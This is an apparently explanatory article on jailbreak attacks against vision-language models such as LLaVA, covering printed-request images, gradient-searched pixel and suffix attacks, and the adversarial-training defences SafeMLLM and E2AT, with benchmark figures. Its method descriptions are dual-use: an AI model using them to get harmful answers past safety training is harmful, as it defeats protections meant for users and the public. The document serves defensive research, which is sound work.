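# Adversarial training of multimodal models on automatically searched worst-case image-text prompts

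## What are these attacks, and what does "worst case" mean?

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images, so a user can attach a photograph or chart, ask a question about it and get a written answer. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud. A jailbreak is an input designed to get a harmful answer anyway, and images have created new ways to build one. Adversarial training is a defence in which a program searches for the inputs on which the model fails worst, and the developer updates the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) so that it handles those inputs safely. The search then starts again on the updated model. Safety fine-tuning, a simpler alternative, involves no search and trains the model on a fixed set of harmful requests paired with safe answers.

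### From pixels to the language model

Much of the research on image jailbreaks uses LLaVA, an open family of models whose design Liu, Li and colleagues described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). An image encoder turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors. A projector, which was a single matrix in the original version, converts each vector to the length of a word embedding, the list of numbers the model uses to represent a piece of text. The language model, an open chat model named Vicuna, then receives the converted vectors, called visual tokens, in one sequence with the embeddings of the typed words and writes its answer from both.

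*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, which replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network and raised the image size to 336 × 336 pixels. The encoder cuts each image into 24 × 24 = 576 patches of 14 × 14 pixels, and each patch becomes one visual token. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes the language model's full input as these 576 vectors followed by the text embeddings. An image therefore takes up about as much of the input as a page of typed text. Visual tokens can also take almost any value, whereas each text token (a word or a fragment of one) must be one of about 32,000 fixed vectors, the entries in the model's vocabulary.

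Developers train LLaVA in two stages. They first train only the projector, on 595,000 captioned images, while keeping the encoder and the language model frozen. Then they train the projector and the language model together on 158,000 machine-written samples of conversation, description and reasoning about pictures. Both stages aim to make the model talk sensibly about images. The language model's tendency to refuse is supposed to carry over from its earlier training on text.

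### Why refusals learned on text may fail on images

Some of that earlier training is lost. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) sent the same text-only requests to several vision-language models and to the language models they were built on. Vicuna-7B failed to refuse 9.5% of the 200 unsafe questions in the XSTest test, while LLaVA-1.5-7B, which is built on it, failed to refuse 26.5%. On another set of harmful instructions, MiniGPT-v2 complied with 19%, while Llama 2, the model it was built on, complied with none. Unsafe training data caused part of the loss. An automatic classifier flagged 247 unsafe samples in LLaVA's training set, but retraining without them lowered the XSTest figure only to 22.5%, so most of the loss came from data the classifier had passed as harmless.

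Forgetting cannot account for everything, because the same words can get a refusal when typed and an answer when printed in a picture. Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023), in *FigStep*, compared the two directly on 50 harmful questions. With all the wording in the text box, LLaVA gave prohibited answers to 60% and MiniGPT-4 to 30%. With the harmful part moved into an image, the figures were 92% and 90%. Plots of the models' internal states pointed to a reason: for typed questions, harmful and harmless ones formed separate clusters, and for questions printed in images the clusters overlapped. (A third model, CogVLM, did not separate them in any format.)

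Later work has mostly added detail to this explanation. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes multimodal inputs as shifting away from the region of internal space where the language model learned its safety behaviour, and reports that adjusting the internal states while the model runs, without retraining, recovers much of that behaviour. *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that images and texts with the same meaning are poorly aligned in the layers where refusal begins, and that adding a text's internal states to those of the image makes the model significantly safer on toxic images. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) traces the gap between image and text embeddings to pretraining, and finds that models with a wider gap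 are more likely to answer harmful prompts.

An intervention of this kind might work by undoing the shift, or simply by pushing the model towards refusal. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, designed theirs to separate these two effects. They defined the refusal direction as the model's average internal state on harmful texts it refused minus its average on harmful texts it answered. They then measured the "drift", which is the average displacement between a text and its multimodal counterpart, and removed any component along the refusal direction. The larger the drift, the more the refused and answered requests overlapped. Subtracting the drift from the model's internal state made refusals more frequent, even though the subtraction adds nothing along the refusal direction at that layer. This is fair evidence that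 drift is a cause, though it is not the only one. On image inputs, the three recent models they tested gave harmful answers 82% to 86% of the time, and a version of the correction that adapts to each input cut this to 17%, 31% and 49%. Too strong a correction also damaged ordinary performance.

Adding an image makes some models more likely to answer harmful questions and others less likely. *MMJ-Bench* (Weng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that attaching a blank image to a harmful question raised the average rate of harmful answers across six older open models from 29% to 44% as scored by one judge, and from 23% to 40% as scored by another. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that a blank image lowered attack success on newer hosted models by 5 to 18 points, but three of four models also refused many more harmless questions on sensitive subjects. Since a blank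 image adds no information about the request, the models' decisions to refuse seem to depend on whether an image is present as well as on what is asked.

### Kinds of attack and kinds of access

A perturbation attack makes small, optimised changes to an image's pixels or adds an optimised string of text. For example, a program can adjust every pixel in a photograph of a cat by a few brightness levels until the model describes a toaster. A person comparing the original and altered photographs sees no difference. The added text looks like meaningless characters after an ordinary question.

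A structure-based attack visibly puts the request into the image, as readable text or as a depicted object. For example, someone might print "sourdough bread" on a white card, attach a picture of the card and type "explain how to make this". The model reads the card and supplies a recipe. Text-trained refusal works best on the typed part of the request, which still looks harmless if the card names something dangerous.

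What an attacker can do also depends on their access to the model. White-box access means having the model's weights and gradients. A gradient here is a list of numbers, one per pixel, that describe how the model's output would respond to a slight change in each pixel. Black-box access means seeing only the model's answers. Perturbation attacks need gradients, so an attacker without them has to optimise the image on an open model and hope it also works on the target, or estimate the gradient through a large number of queries. Structure-based attacks don't need gradients. In the survey by Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, 36 of 65 works assume black-box access, 16 assume white-box access, and the rest are mixed or in between.

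White-box access is the harder test for a defence, and it is also the realistic one for any model with downloadable weights. The attack is adaptive because the attacker can run a new search on the defended model instead of relying on attacks that worked on an earlier version.

### How researchers score attacks and defences

The usual measure is attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that a judge counts as producing a harmful answer. ASR figures are hard to interpret because they depend on who judges, how many tries the attacker gets and what counts as harm.

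FigStep, introduced by Gong and colleagues, is a structure-based, black-box attack that prints a reworded version of the harmful request in an image and adds an innocuous instruction about the image. On 500 questions and six open models, it reached an average ASR of 82.5%, compared with 44.8% when the same questions were typed plainly. People judged every answer by hand, and the attack counted as successful if any one of five tries worked. Weng and colleagues ran FigStep on a different set of 200 questions and a partly different set of models. Their average ASR was 52% with one automatic judge and 25% with the other, for the same answers. ASRs from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and comparisons in which a single team runs every defence through the same pipeline deserve more trust.

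*MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) is the other structure-based test that recurs in this field. Some papers call its attack QR, for "query-relevant", because each image relates to the question. It has 1,680 questions in 13 scenarios. Each question has three images (a generated image of the key phrase, the phrase in print, and both together), which gives 5,040 image-text pairs. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average ASR was 41% with text alone and 72% with the combined image, and nearly all of the increase came from the printed phrase.

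That average combines eight scenarios of plain harm, such as fraud or malware, with five that test something very different. In the legal, financial and health scenarios, an answer counts as unsafe if it lacks a disclaimer and a risk warning, and in the two political ones, if it expresses an opinion. Text alone already scored between 79% and 95% on these five. Over the eight scenarios of plain harm, the unweighted mean rises from about 11% to 56%. The attack is therefore stronger in the scenarios that matter most than the overall average suggests, and a defence can improve that average considerably just by teaching the model to add disclaimers.

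A model can also have a low ASR because it misunderstands the prompts. CogVLM gave harmful answers to only 8% of FigStep's questions when they were typed as plain text, largely because it misunderstood them, but to 87% under the attack. Liu and colleagues found the same problem on MM-SafetyBench, so they also recorded how often models refuse. The newer benchmark *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and grades the severity of the harm, how well each part of the input conceals it, and the quality of the defensive answer. It argues that one-dimensional scores hide too much.

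VLGuard is a safety dataset that Zong and colleagues assembled from 2,000 training images, about half of them harmful. Each harmful image has one instruction with a safe answer, and each harmless image has a safe and an unsafe instruction, which makes about 3,000 pairs. A separate set of 1,000 images is used for testing. Researchers also use the name VLGuard for a model fine-tuned on this data, which is the standard baseline for adversarial training. The fine-tuning mixes in ordinary questions because a model trained only on VLGuard may start to refuse too much. In *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that the tuned model resisted FigStep but failed against white-box attacks.

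A defence can make a model worse at ordinary, harmless tasks, so papers also report performance on these tasks, called utility. The most common test is *MM-Vet* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which has 200 images and 218 questions that combine six abilities: recognition, reading text, knowledge, spatial awareness, writing and arithmetic. GPT-4 grades each answer from 0 to 1, and the score is the mean as a percentage. LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 31.1. With so few questions, a score near 30 has a standard error of up to about three points, so a loss of one or two points after safety training may be chance, although two models that answer the same questions can be compared a little more precisely. MM-Vet also tests only single images with single questions, a gap that *MM-Vet v2* (2024) was designed to fill.

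### The worst case as a formula

Adversarial training has a compact mathematical statement:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

In this formula, x is the input, an image with its text, and y is the answer the developer wants, which for a harmful request is a refusal or some other safe reply. δ is a change to the input, and Δ is the set of all changes the attacker may make. For text, x + δ means replacing or adding tokens, since words can't be summed like brightness values. L is the loss, which grows as the model gives y a lower probability and is usually the negative logarithm of that probability. The inner maximum is the loss under the most damaging allowed change, and E averages it over examples drawn from the training data D. The outer minimum is taken over θ, the model's weights, to make this average worst-case loss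 as small as possible.

If Δ contains only "no change", there is no inner maximum to compute, and training is just safety fine-tuning. Adversarial training differs from it only in the choice of Δ and the method of finding the maximum.

The worst case depends on Δ, the set of allowed changes. Researchers commonly limit the size of a pixel change. Jain and colleagues write this limit as a norm, and the most widely used norm limits the largest change to any single value, for example to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. A FigStep image is far outside such a set because black letters on a white background change pixels by the full 255 steps. A model could therefore minimize the formula exactly for small pixel changes and still answer every FigStep request. Widening the set can only raise the worst-case loss, and it also makes the search harder.

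The method of search matters just as much, because nobody can compute the maximum loss exactly for a large network. In this field, a "worst-case input" nearly always means the worst input that a particular search found, and its loss may be lower than the true maximum. A low loss after the search may mean that the model is robust or that the search was weak, and the training run doesn't show which. A defender who trains and tests with the same weak search can therefore report excellent results for a fragile model.

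### Searching among pixels

For images the standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). The name fits an attacker who minimises the loss on a chosen harmful answer. To maximise the loss on the safe answer, as in the formula above, the same procedure climbs instead:

1. Start with no change, or with a small random one inside the allowed set.
2. Run the model on the changed image and compute the loss.
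3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, with the weights held fixed.
4. Move each value by a small step, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
5. Project back into the allowed set: cut any total change beyond the limit back to the limit, and keep every value within the range of valid colours.
6. Return to step 2, for anything from a handful of rounds to several hundred, and keep the result.

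A linear model shows why this works so well. Suppose the loss is a weighted sum of pixel values, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on. A change δ then adds w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … to the loss. If each δᵢ must stay between −e and e, the loss rises most when every δᵢ has size e and the same sign as its weight. The total increase is then e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + …).

A colour image of 336 × 336 pixels has 336 × 336 × 3 = 338,688 values. Let the mean absolute weight be only 0.001, and let e be 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain is then 338,688 × 0.001 × 0.031, or about 10.6. If the loss is a negative logarithm of probability, this gain divides the probability of the safe answer by roughly 40,000, though no pixel changes visibly. With equal weights, random noise of the same size typically changes the loss by only about 0.02, nearly 600 times less, because its positive and negative effects mostly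 cancel. The attack works because a search coordinates many small changes so that their effects add up, and a model that handles noisy photographs well may therefore have no defence against it.

In the linear case, a single step of size e reaches the maximum. Real networks are nonlinear, so the gradient at the starting image becomes unreliable further away. PGD therefore takes short steps and recomputes the gradient each time. It can still stop at a local maximum, so careful testers restart it from several random points.

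### Searching among words, and how the method reached multimodal models

Text is harder to search than images. A pixel can go from 0.500 to 0.501, but there is no word a thousandth of the way from "cat" to "dog", so a small step along the gradient does not land on another valid token. Trying every string is infeasible, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a string of 20 tokens has about 10⁹⁰ possible values. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the best-known perturbation attack on text, uses the gradient to suggest which tokens to swap and then tests many candidate swaps by running the model. Gong and colleagues report that it took 128,000 queries in their comparison. That may be feasible for an attacker who runs the search once, but usually not for a developer who wants new attacks at every round of training.

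One way around this is to search over embeddings. The program adjusts the numbers that represent the tokens without requiring them to correspond to real words, so PGD-style steps work again. Every real string of the same length is also a point in this space, so an unrestricted embedding search is in principle at least as strong as a search over text. But it can also search inputs that no one could type. The other way is to have a second language model rewrite the request, look at how the target responds and try again. This produces readable attacks and needs no gradients, but it has no rule for which changes will make the attack stronger.

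Adversarial training comes from image classification. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the linear argument above in 2014, together with a one-step attack, and trained classifiers on the results. Madry and colleagues wrote the problem in its min-max form in 2017 and used PGD for the inner maximum, which set the pattern for later work. Serious versions for text arrived in 2024. R2D2, from Mazeika and colleagues, trained a language model to refuse when attacked with GCG strings from a continually updated pool. Xhonneux and colleagues moved the search into the embeddings, which greatly reduced the compute needed for each round, and latent adversarial training changed the activations between the model's layers. Multimodal models followed in early 2025 with SafeMLLM, which Yin and colleagues describe as the first adversarial tuning of such models. They argued against simply reusing the text methods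 because an attack on a vision-language model can come through the image, the text or both at once, and because a model hardened only against discrete strings stays weak against noisy images, whose values vary continuously.

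## How is a model trained on attacks found by following gradients?

A developer training a vision-language model on gradient-based attacks first has to choose which weights to update: those of the image encoder, the projector, the language model, or some combination. The choice limits what the training can achieve. The encoder can learn to produce nearly the same visual tokens for an altered photograph as for the original. Only the language model can learn to refuse, because it writes the answers, but its information about the image is limited to what the encoder and projector pass on.

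### Training the image encoder

LLaVA takes its image encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to give matching images and captions similar embeddings. Small pixel changes can greatly alter CLIP's image embeddings. The simplest defences therefore retrain only the encoder and put it back into the finished vision-language model.

TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2022 for image classification, trains on labelled photographs. PGD alters each photograph to move its embedding away from the embedding of the correct class name, and the training step moves it back. The loss does not keep the embeddings of unaltered photographs where they were, which causes problems in LLaVA because its projector and language model have already adapted to the original embeddings.

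FARE, from *Robust CLIP* by Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), avoids the problem and needs no labels. Its loss for an image x is

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi;x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

Here φ_orig is the original CLIP encoder, which stays frozen, φ is the copy being trained, and ε is the most any pixel value can change. Each training step searches for the altered image whose embedding under φ is furthest from the clean image's embedding under φ_orig, then updates φ to reduce that distance.

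The allowed changes include leaving the image as it is, so the loss is at least the new encoder's squared error on the clean image. If the loss for an image is L, the clean image's new embedding lies within √L of its old one. By the triangle inequality, the embedding of every allowed altered version then lies within 2√L of the clean image's new embedding. The loss therefore controls both the encoder's compatibility with the rest of LLaVA and its robustness.

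FARE helps considerably, but less than early tests suggested. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) put several encoders into LLaVA-1.5-7B and attacked the whole model with APGD, a form of PGD that sets its own step size, with a limit of 8/255. After a single run of 100 steps, LLaVA with FARE had a caption score of 39.0. A stronger version of the attack, which aims at several correct answers instead of one and attacks the surviving images again at higher numerical precision, lowered the score to 13.0, so two-thirds of the robustness in the first test came from the weakness of the attack.

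The table shows average scores under the stronger attack on two captioning datasets and four sets of questions about images, with 500 images from each. The caption score is CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions and can exceed 100. The question score is accuracy in per cent.

| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5-7B | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
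| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| ViT-B/16, adversarially trained on ImageNet | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 10.1 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |

AdvXLCLIP-L is an encoder the same size as LLaVA's usual one. Its developers used adversarial training from the start, on image-text pairs from across the web, instead of making an already trained CLIP robust. Its embeddings don't match CLIP's, so Malik and colleagues had to run both of LLaVA's usual training stages with the new encoder. The resulting model is far more robust than LLaVA with FARE and loses less performance on clean images.

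Malik and colleagues attribute the limit on FARE's performance to the requirement that it stay close to CLIP. Their comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because FARE also learned from far less data, only the ImageNet photographs. Dropping the requirement is evidently not enough, since the ViT-B/16 encoder doesn't have it and still did worse than FARE, although that encoder is a smaller network. Their other conclusion, that large-scale adversarial pretraining on images together with text matters most, has better support.

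One low-compute way to choose an encoder before retraining LLaVA is to fit a single linear map from the candidate's features to CLIP's, then check how well the mapped features still match the right class names when PGD alters the images. The large encoders with image-text pretraining did well on this check and later inside LLaVA, while those trained only on ImageNet did poorly.

Attacks aimed at one specific false caption gave the same ranking. With 10,000 steps per image, they succeeded almost every time against ordinary CLIP. FARE resisted some of them at a limit of 4/255 but few at 8/255, and AdvXLCLIP-L resisted them at both limits. The test used only 25 images, with three target captions each.

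For jailbreaks, a robust encoder has a more basic limitation. In *Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, Lu, Pang and colleagues (2025) swapped a Robust CLIP encoder into LLaVA-1.5-7B, and the average ASR over five kinds of attack fell only from 45.2% to 43.8%. Three of the five carry the attack in the text, which never passes through the encoder. FigStep uses the image, but its ASR fell only from 36% to 34%. This is expected, because FARE trains the encoder to preserve what an image shows, and a FigStep image shows a legible request.

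### Searching among embeddings: SafeMLLM

SafeMLLM freezes the encoder and trains the projector and the language model. It updates both with LoRA, a common method that reduces the number of trained parameters by keeping the existing weights fixed and training small matrices added to them.

Yin and colleagues judged that the direct way to find a worst-case input for this model, optimising an image and a text suffix together, would take too much computation. Every step on the image has to pass through the encoder and 576 visual tokens, and the suffix needs a GCG-style search through the vocabulary. They instead optimise two blocks of eight free embeddings directly. The first block replaces the adversarial image and goes before the harmful request, where visual tokens normally go, so the input contains no actual image. The second goes after the request and replaces the adversarial suffix.

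As in any embedding search, the blocks don't have to match any real input. There may be no photograph that the encoder and projector would turn into the front block, so the search covers inputs that no attacker could send.

Free blocks also miss some inputs that an attacker could send. In a model with seven billion weights, each embedding has 4,096 entries, so the front block has 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 adjustable numbers. An image of 336 × 336 pixels has 338,688, and it fills 576 positions instead of eight. A model that resists the free blocks may therefore still be vulnerable to images, so its resistance to them must be tested with real images. Yin and colleagues trained a version with a real adversarial image in place of the front block. On LLaVA-13B, each training round took about seven times as long, and an image attack afterwards succeeded 0% of the time against either version. On LLaVA-7B,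 the attack succeeded 5% of the time against the version trained with the real image and 6% against the version trained with the free block.

**The attack loss.** For each harmful request, the search uses two prepared texts. One is c, the opening of a compliant answer ("Sure, here is ..."), and the other is r, a refusal. Let p(c) and p(r) be the probabilities that the model gives these texts after the front block, the request and the back block. The search changes the blocks to minimise

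$$L_{\text{attack}}=-\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(c_n)\;-\;\lambda\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(\log p(c_n)-\log p(r_n)\big)$$

The sum runs over the N requests in the batch. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and λ is a weight that Yin and colleagues set to 0.1.

The first sum, the target term, makes the compliant opening more likely. This may not be enough, because a tiny probability can grow many times larger and still be lower than the probability of refusal. The second sum, the contrastive term, rewards the attack for making compliance more likely relative to refusal.

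The term −log σ(d), where d = log p(c) − log p(r), has less effect on the search as compliance becomes likelier relative to refusal. Its slope has size 1/(1 + eᵈ). When refusal is much likelier, say at d = −15, the slope is almost exactly 1. It falls to about 0.0025 once compliance is well ahead, say at d = 6. A plain penalty on log p(r) would not weaken this way. Because log p(r) can fall without limit, the search could keep lowering its loss by making the model produce nonsense, and Yin and colleagues warn of this outcome.

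**The defence and utility losses.** When the search ends, the blocks stay fixed and the weights change. The defence loss is the attack loss with the two texts exchanged:

$$L_{\text{defence}}=-\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(r_n)\;-\;\lambda\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(\log p(r_n)-\log p(c_n)\big)$$

Training on this alone would reward a model that refuses everything. A third loss therefore covers ordinary questions q about images I, with correct answers y:

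$$L_{\text{utility}}=-\sum_{j=1}^{H}\log p(y_j\mid I_j,q_j)$$

Each update minimises the sum of the defence and utility losses. One model trained without the utility loss refused to count the sinks in a photograph of a bathroom.

One round of training goes as follows:

1. Draw four harmful requests from a set of 100. GPT-4 Turbo supplies a compliant opening and a refusal for each, with instructions to vary the wording.
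2. Fill the two blocks with the embeddings of randomly chosen tokens.
3. Hold the model's weights fixed and take 40 gradient steps on the blocks to lower the attack loss. All four requests share the same two blocks, which favours attacks that work on more than one request.
4. Hold the blocks fixed and compute the defence loss on the four requests.
5. Draw four ordinary image questions from a set of 500 and compute the utility loss.
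6. Update the LoRA matrices once to lower the sum, discard the blocks and begin again.

Training runs for 250 rounds, so each harmful request appears about ten times. Each appearance uses newly searched blocks, whereas safety fine-tuning would repeat the same inputs.

### How well SafeMLLM held up

Yin and colleagues attacked six models: the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-v4 and InstructBLIP. Four of their six attacks are white-box, and they ran the search for these on the models after training.

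ImgJP optimises one image on 25 harmful questions, with no limit on how much the pixels may change, and tests it on 100 other questions. VAA also optimises an image, but it makes the model more likely to produce a small set of toxic sentences rather than a compliant opening. GCG optimises a single 32-token suffix on 25 questions and tests it on 100 others. AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to write a separate, readable jailbreak for each question. The two black-box attacks are FigStep and a small version of MM-SafetyBench.

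The paper appeared at the CVPR conference in 2026, about a year after its first release. The average ASRs in the conference version, in per cent, are:

| Attack | No defence | R2D2 | CAT | SafeMLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImgJP (image) | 51.3 | 27.3 | 11.3 | 5.2 |
| VAA (image) | 32.9 | 8.8 | 4.8 | 1.3 |
| GCG (text) | 33.8 | 15.8 | 4.8 | 0 |
| AutoDAN (text) | 66.7 | 32.3 | 22.3 | 1.3 |
| FigStep (printed request) | 38.0 | 20.3 | 19.3 | 1.0 |
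| MM-SafetyBench (printed phrase and picture) | 26.6 | 13.4 | 10.4 | 2.3 |

The February 2025 release reported larger reductions in ASR, from 64% to 1.5% for ImgJP, 59% to 0% for GCG, 81.2% to 0.2% for AutoDAN and 35% to 0% for FigStep. SafeMLLM's scores on the two LLaVA models are the same in the later version by Yin and colleagues, so the change in its averages comes from the other models. The conclusion still holds, but the remaining ASR for image attacks is about three times as high as in the first release.

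R2D2 is the text method that trains on GCG strings, and CAT is the embedding method of Xhonneux and colleagues. Yin and colleagues applied each to the language model alone and then reconnected the encoder and projector. Neither method trains with images, yet under ImgJP on LLaVA-7B, the ASR was 61% with R2D2 and only 9% with CAT, compared with 75% with no defence and 6% with SafeMLLM. On this model, most of the protection against image attacks seems to come from searching over continuous embeddings instead of real words. SafeMLLM beats CAT by only three percentage points here, but by much more against AutoDAN (1% versus 27%) and FigStep (0% versus 12%).

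VLGuard, the safety fine-tuning baseline, showed the opposite pattern. On LLaVA-7B, it cut the success rate of FigStep to 2% and of MM-SafetyBench to 0%. But the gradient-based attacks ImgJP and GCG succeeded 88% and 79% of the time, more often than against the original model (75% and 62%). On LLaVA-13B, their success rates were lower, at 36% and 26%, but still far from safe. Training on fixed examples of harmful images taught the model to refuse similar inputs, but a new gradient search found inputs it didn't refuse.

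SafeMLLM's low score on FigStep is harder to explain, because its training includes no images with printed requests. The model may have become better at connecting a printed request with a typed one, or it may refuse more readily. The ASR can't distinguish between these explanations. The zeros also come from small tests. Zero successes in 100 prompts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, or about 6% for FigStep, which had only 50 prompts. GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses and counted only detailed harmful content as a success, so a response that only promised to help was scored as safe.

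### Which parts of SafeMLLM matter

Yin and colleagues removed one component at a time, retrained the three 13B models and attacked them with ImgJP. When they removed a loss term, they removed it from both the attack and the defence. The resulting ASRs, in per cent, were:

| Component removed | MiniGPT-v4-13B | InstructBLIP-13B | LLaVA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Block before the request | 5 | 23 | 1 |
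| Block after the request | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Target terms | 8 | 20 | 0 |
| Contrastive terms | 23 | 18 | 0 |

The contrastive terms have the largest average effect, but the ranking depends on the model. On InstructBLIP, removing the front block did slightly more damage than removing the contrastive terms. The small effect of the back block is unsurprising, since ImgJP attacks through the image and never adds a suffix. A test with GCG might have reversed the order of the blocks. On LLaVA, removing any one part made no visible difference. Yin and colleagues suggest that its language model was already better aligned, so the LLaVA results are weak evidence about which parts are necessary.

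The target terms also prevent a failure that ASR would miss. The contrastive term depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the refusal and the compliant opening. If a model gives them probabilities of 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻⁴⁰, the logarithms differ by about 46 and the contrastive loss is practically zero, although the model would almost never produce either text. Yin and colleagues found that models trained without the target terms often replied with strings of disconnected word fragments, which a judge checking for harmful content would pass. With the target term, a refusal probability of 10⁻²⁰ gives a loss of about 46, so training has to make the refusal itself likely.

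On MiniGPT-v4-13B, raising λ improved protection up to about 0.1, after which the ASR changed by no more than two points. Longer blocks also helped at first, but the defence got worse again at 64 embeddings per block. Yin and colleagues think that so many free vectors make training harder. If so, a stronger search doesn't automatically produce a more robust model, because training must also be able to adjust the weights to resist the attacks it finds.

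### Searching real pixels and real words: E2AT

The other main method in this family searches for images and strings that an attacker could actually submit. Lu and colleagues released it in March 2025 as ProEAT and later renamed it E2AT. They called it the first adversarial training against multimodal jailbreaks, weeks after Yin and colleagues had made the same claim about their own method. A third method, ADPO, came out in the same period.

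E2AT begins from an idea close to FARE's but applies it to the projector. PGD changes an image, within a limit of 8/255, to push the projector's output as far as possible from its output for the clean image. Training then minimises the squared distance

$$L_{\text{projector}}=\big\|F(x+\delta)-F(x)\big\|_2^2$$

where F is the encoder followed by the projector. FARE measures distance from a frozen original, whereas both terms here come from the network in training. As written, the loss would be zero for a projector that gave the same output for every image. Something else has to keep the output informative, and in the full method that is training on ordinary conversations.

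The full method trains the projector and the language model together, and each step has three parts:

1. PGD changes the image to make a chosen harmful answer more likely.
2. GCG searches for a text suffix with the same aim, for 20 iterations.
3. The altered image and text go into the model together, and the update makes a refusal more likely. The same update includes ordinary image questions with their normal answers.

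Lu and colleagues took 520 harmful questions from AdvBench, a standard collection, and paired them with altered ImageNet photographs. The suffix search is short to limit computation. By comparison, Yin and colleagues ran GCG for 500 iterations when they used it as a test attack.

The weights of the adversarial and ordinary losses change during training. The program keeps a running average M of each loss, in which recent values count most, and sets

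$$W_{\text{adv}}=\frac{M_{\text{adv}}}{M_{\text{adv}}+M_{\text{normal}}},\qquad W_{\text{normal}}=1-W_{\text{adv}}$$

within fixed upper and lower bounds. If the average adversarial loss is 3 and the ordinary loss 1, the adversarial part gets a weight of 0.75. If it later falls to 0.5, its weight drops to a third. The objective with the higher loss always gets more of the update, and the developer doesn't have to choose a ratio in advance.

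Lu and colleagues add a term meant to keep the trained model's behaviour consistent with a reference model's, but the formula may not achieve this. The term is α times the weighted sum of the differences between each of the two losses and the reference model's corresponding loss. If the reference model is frozen, as is usual, its losses don't depend on the weights being trained, so subtracting them doesn't change the gradient. The term would then only enlarge each update by a factor of 1 + α.

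The March 2025 release reports average attack success rates over five types of JailBreakV-28K attack: two that hide a request in logical or persuasive wording, one that uses jailbreak templates, FigStep, and the query-relevant images of MM-SafetyBench. The average fell from 45.2% to 5.4% on LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 43.4% to 6.8% on mPLUG-Owl2, and from 26.6% to 0.2% on Bunny, a smaller model. With VLGuard, LLaVA averaged 11.2%, almost entirely because half of the template attacks still succeeded.

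These benchmark prompts do not adapt to the defence, so Lu and colleagues also ran three attacks against the trained LLaVA. The success rate of BAP, which alters image and text together, fell from 68% to 2%, that of GCG from 98% to 8%, and that of AutoDAN from 100% to 8%. These figures can't be compared with SafeMLLM's to rank the two methods, because the attacks or the judges must have differed considerably. GCG succeeded against the undefended LLaVA-7B 98% of the time in this test and 62% of the time in Yin and colleagues' test.

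The release gives two sets of results for what appears to be the same model, LLaVA trained with PGD and GCG. The main comparison gives an ASR of 18% on FigStep and 0% on query-relevant images, while a comparison of search methods gives 7% and 27%, with the same accuracy on ordinary questions. The averages are close (5.4% and 7%), so the broad claim of a large reduction stands, but differences of ten or twenty points on a single attack may not mean much.

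Only one test directly compares searching for the text attack among real tokens with searching among embeddings. Both versions used PGD on the image. The average attack success rate was 12% with the embedding search and 7% with GCG, which searches real tokens. The embedding version did worse on FigStep (41% versus 7%) and on template attacks (17% versus 2%), but better on query-relevant images (0% versus 27%). Since the release gives conflicting figures for FigStep and query-relevant images, the comparison is at most weak evidence against SafeMLLM's choice of embeddings.

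The image search seems to account for most of the safety gain. In one-epoch training runs on Bunny, suffix search alone left the average attack success rate at 27%, the same as with no defence. Ten steps of image search alone brought it to 7%, and adding 50 iterations of suffix search lowered it to 2%. A run with 20 image steps and only 10 suffix iterations gave 7% again. Image search alone even reduced the success of text-only attacks, possibly because the model learned mainly from practising refusals and needed the suffixes less. Changing the loss weights during training had no clear effect on safety. Without it, the average was 6%, which is between the 2% and 7% of the two runs that combined both searches.

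### Adversarial training from a robust encoder

SafeMLLM and E2AT both keep LLaVA's ordinary CLIP encoder. Malik and colleagues asked whether adversarial training can work with that encoder when the model should answer correctly about an altered image instead of refusing. Their inner search alters the image in three PGD steps, within 4/255, to make the correct answer less likely. The outer step trains the projector and language model to give that answer anyway. They do this only in LLaVA's second training stage, when the model learns to follow instructions.

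With ordinary CLIP, the training made the model much worse on clean images and no more robust. The caption score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and question-answering accuracy from 54.5% to 36.5%, while both scores were zero under the strong attack. Malik and colleagues note that the same failure occurred in a concurrent study.

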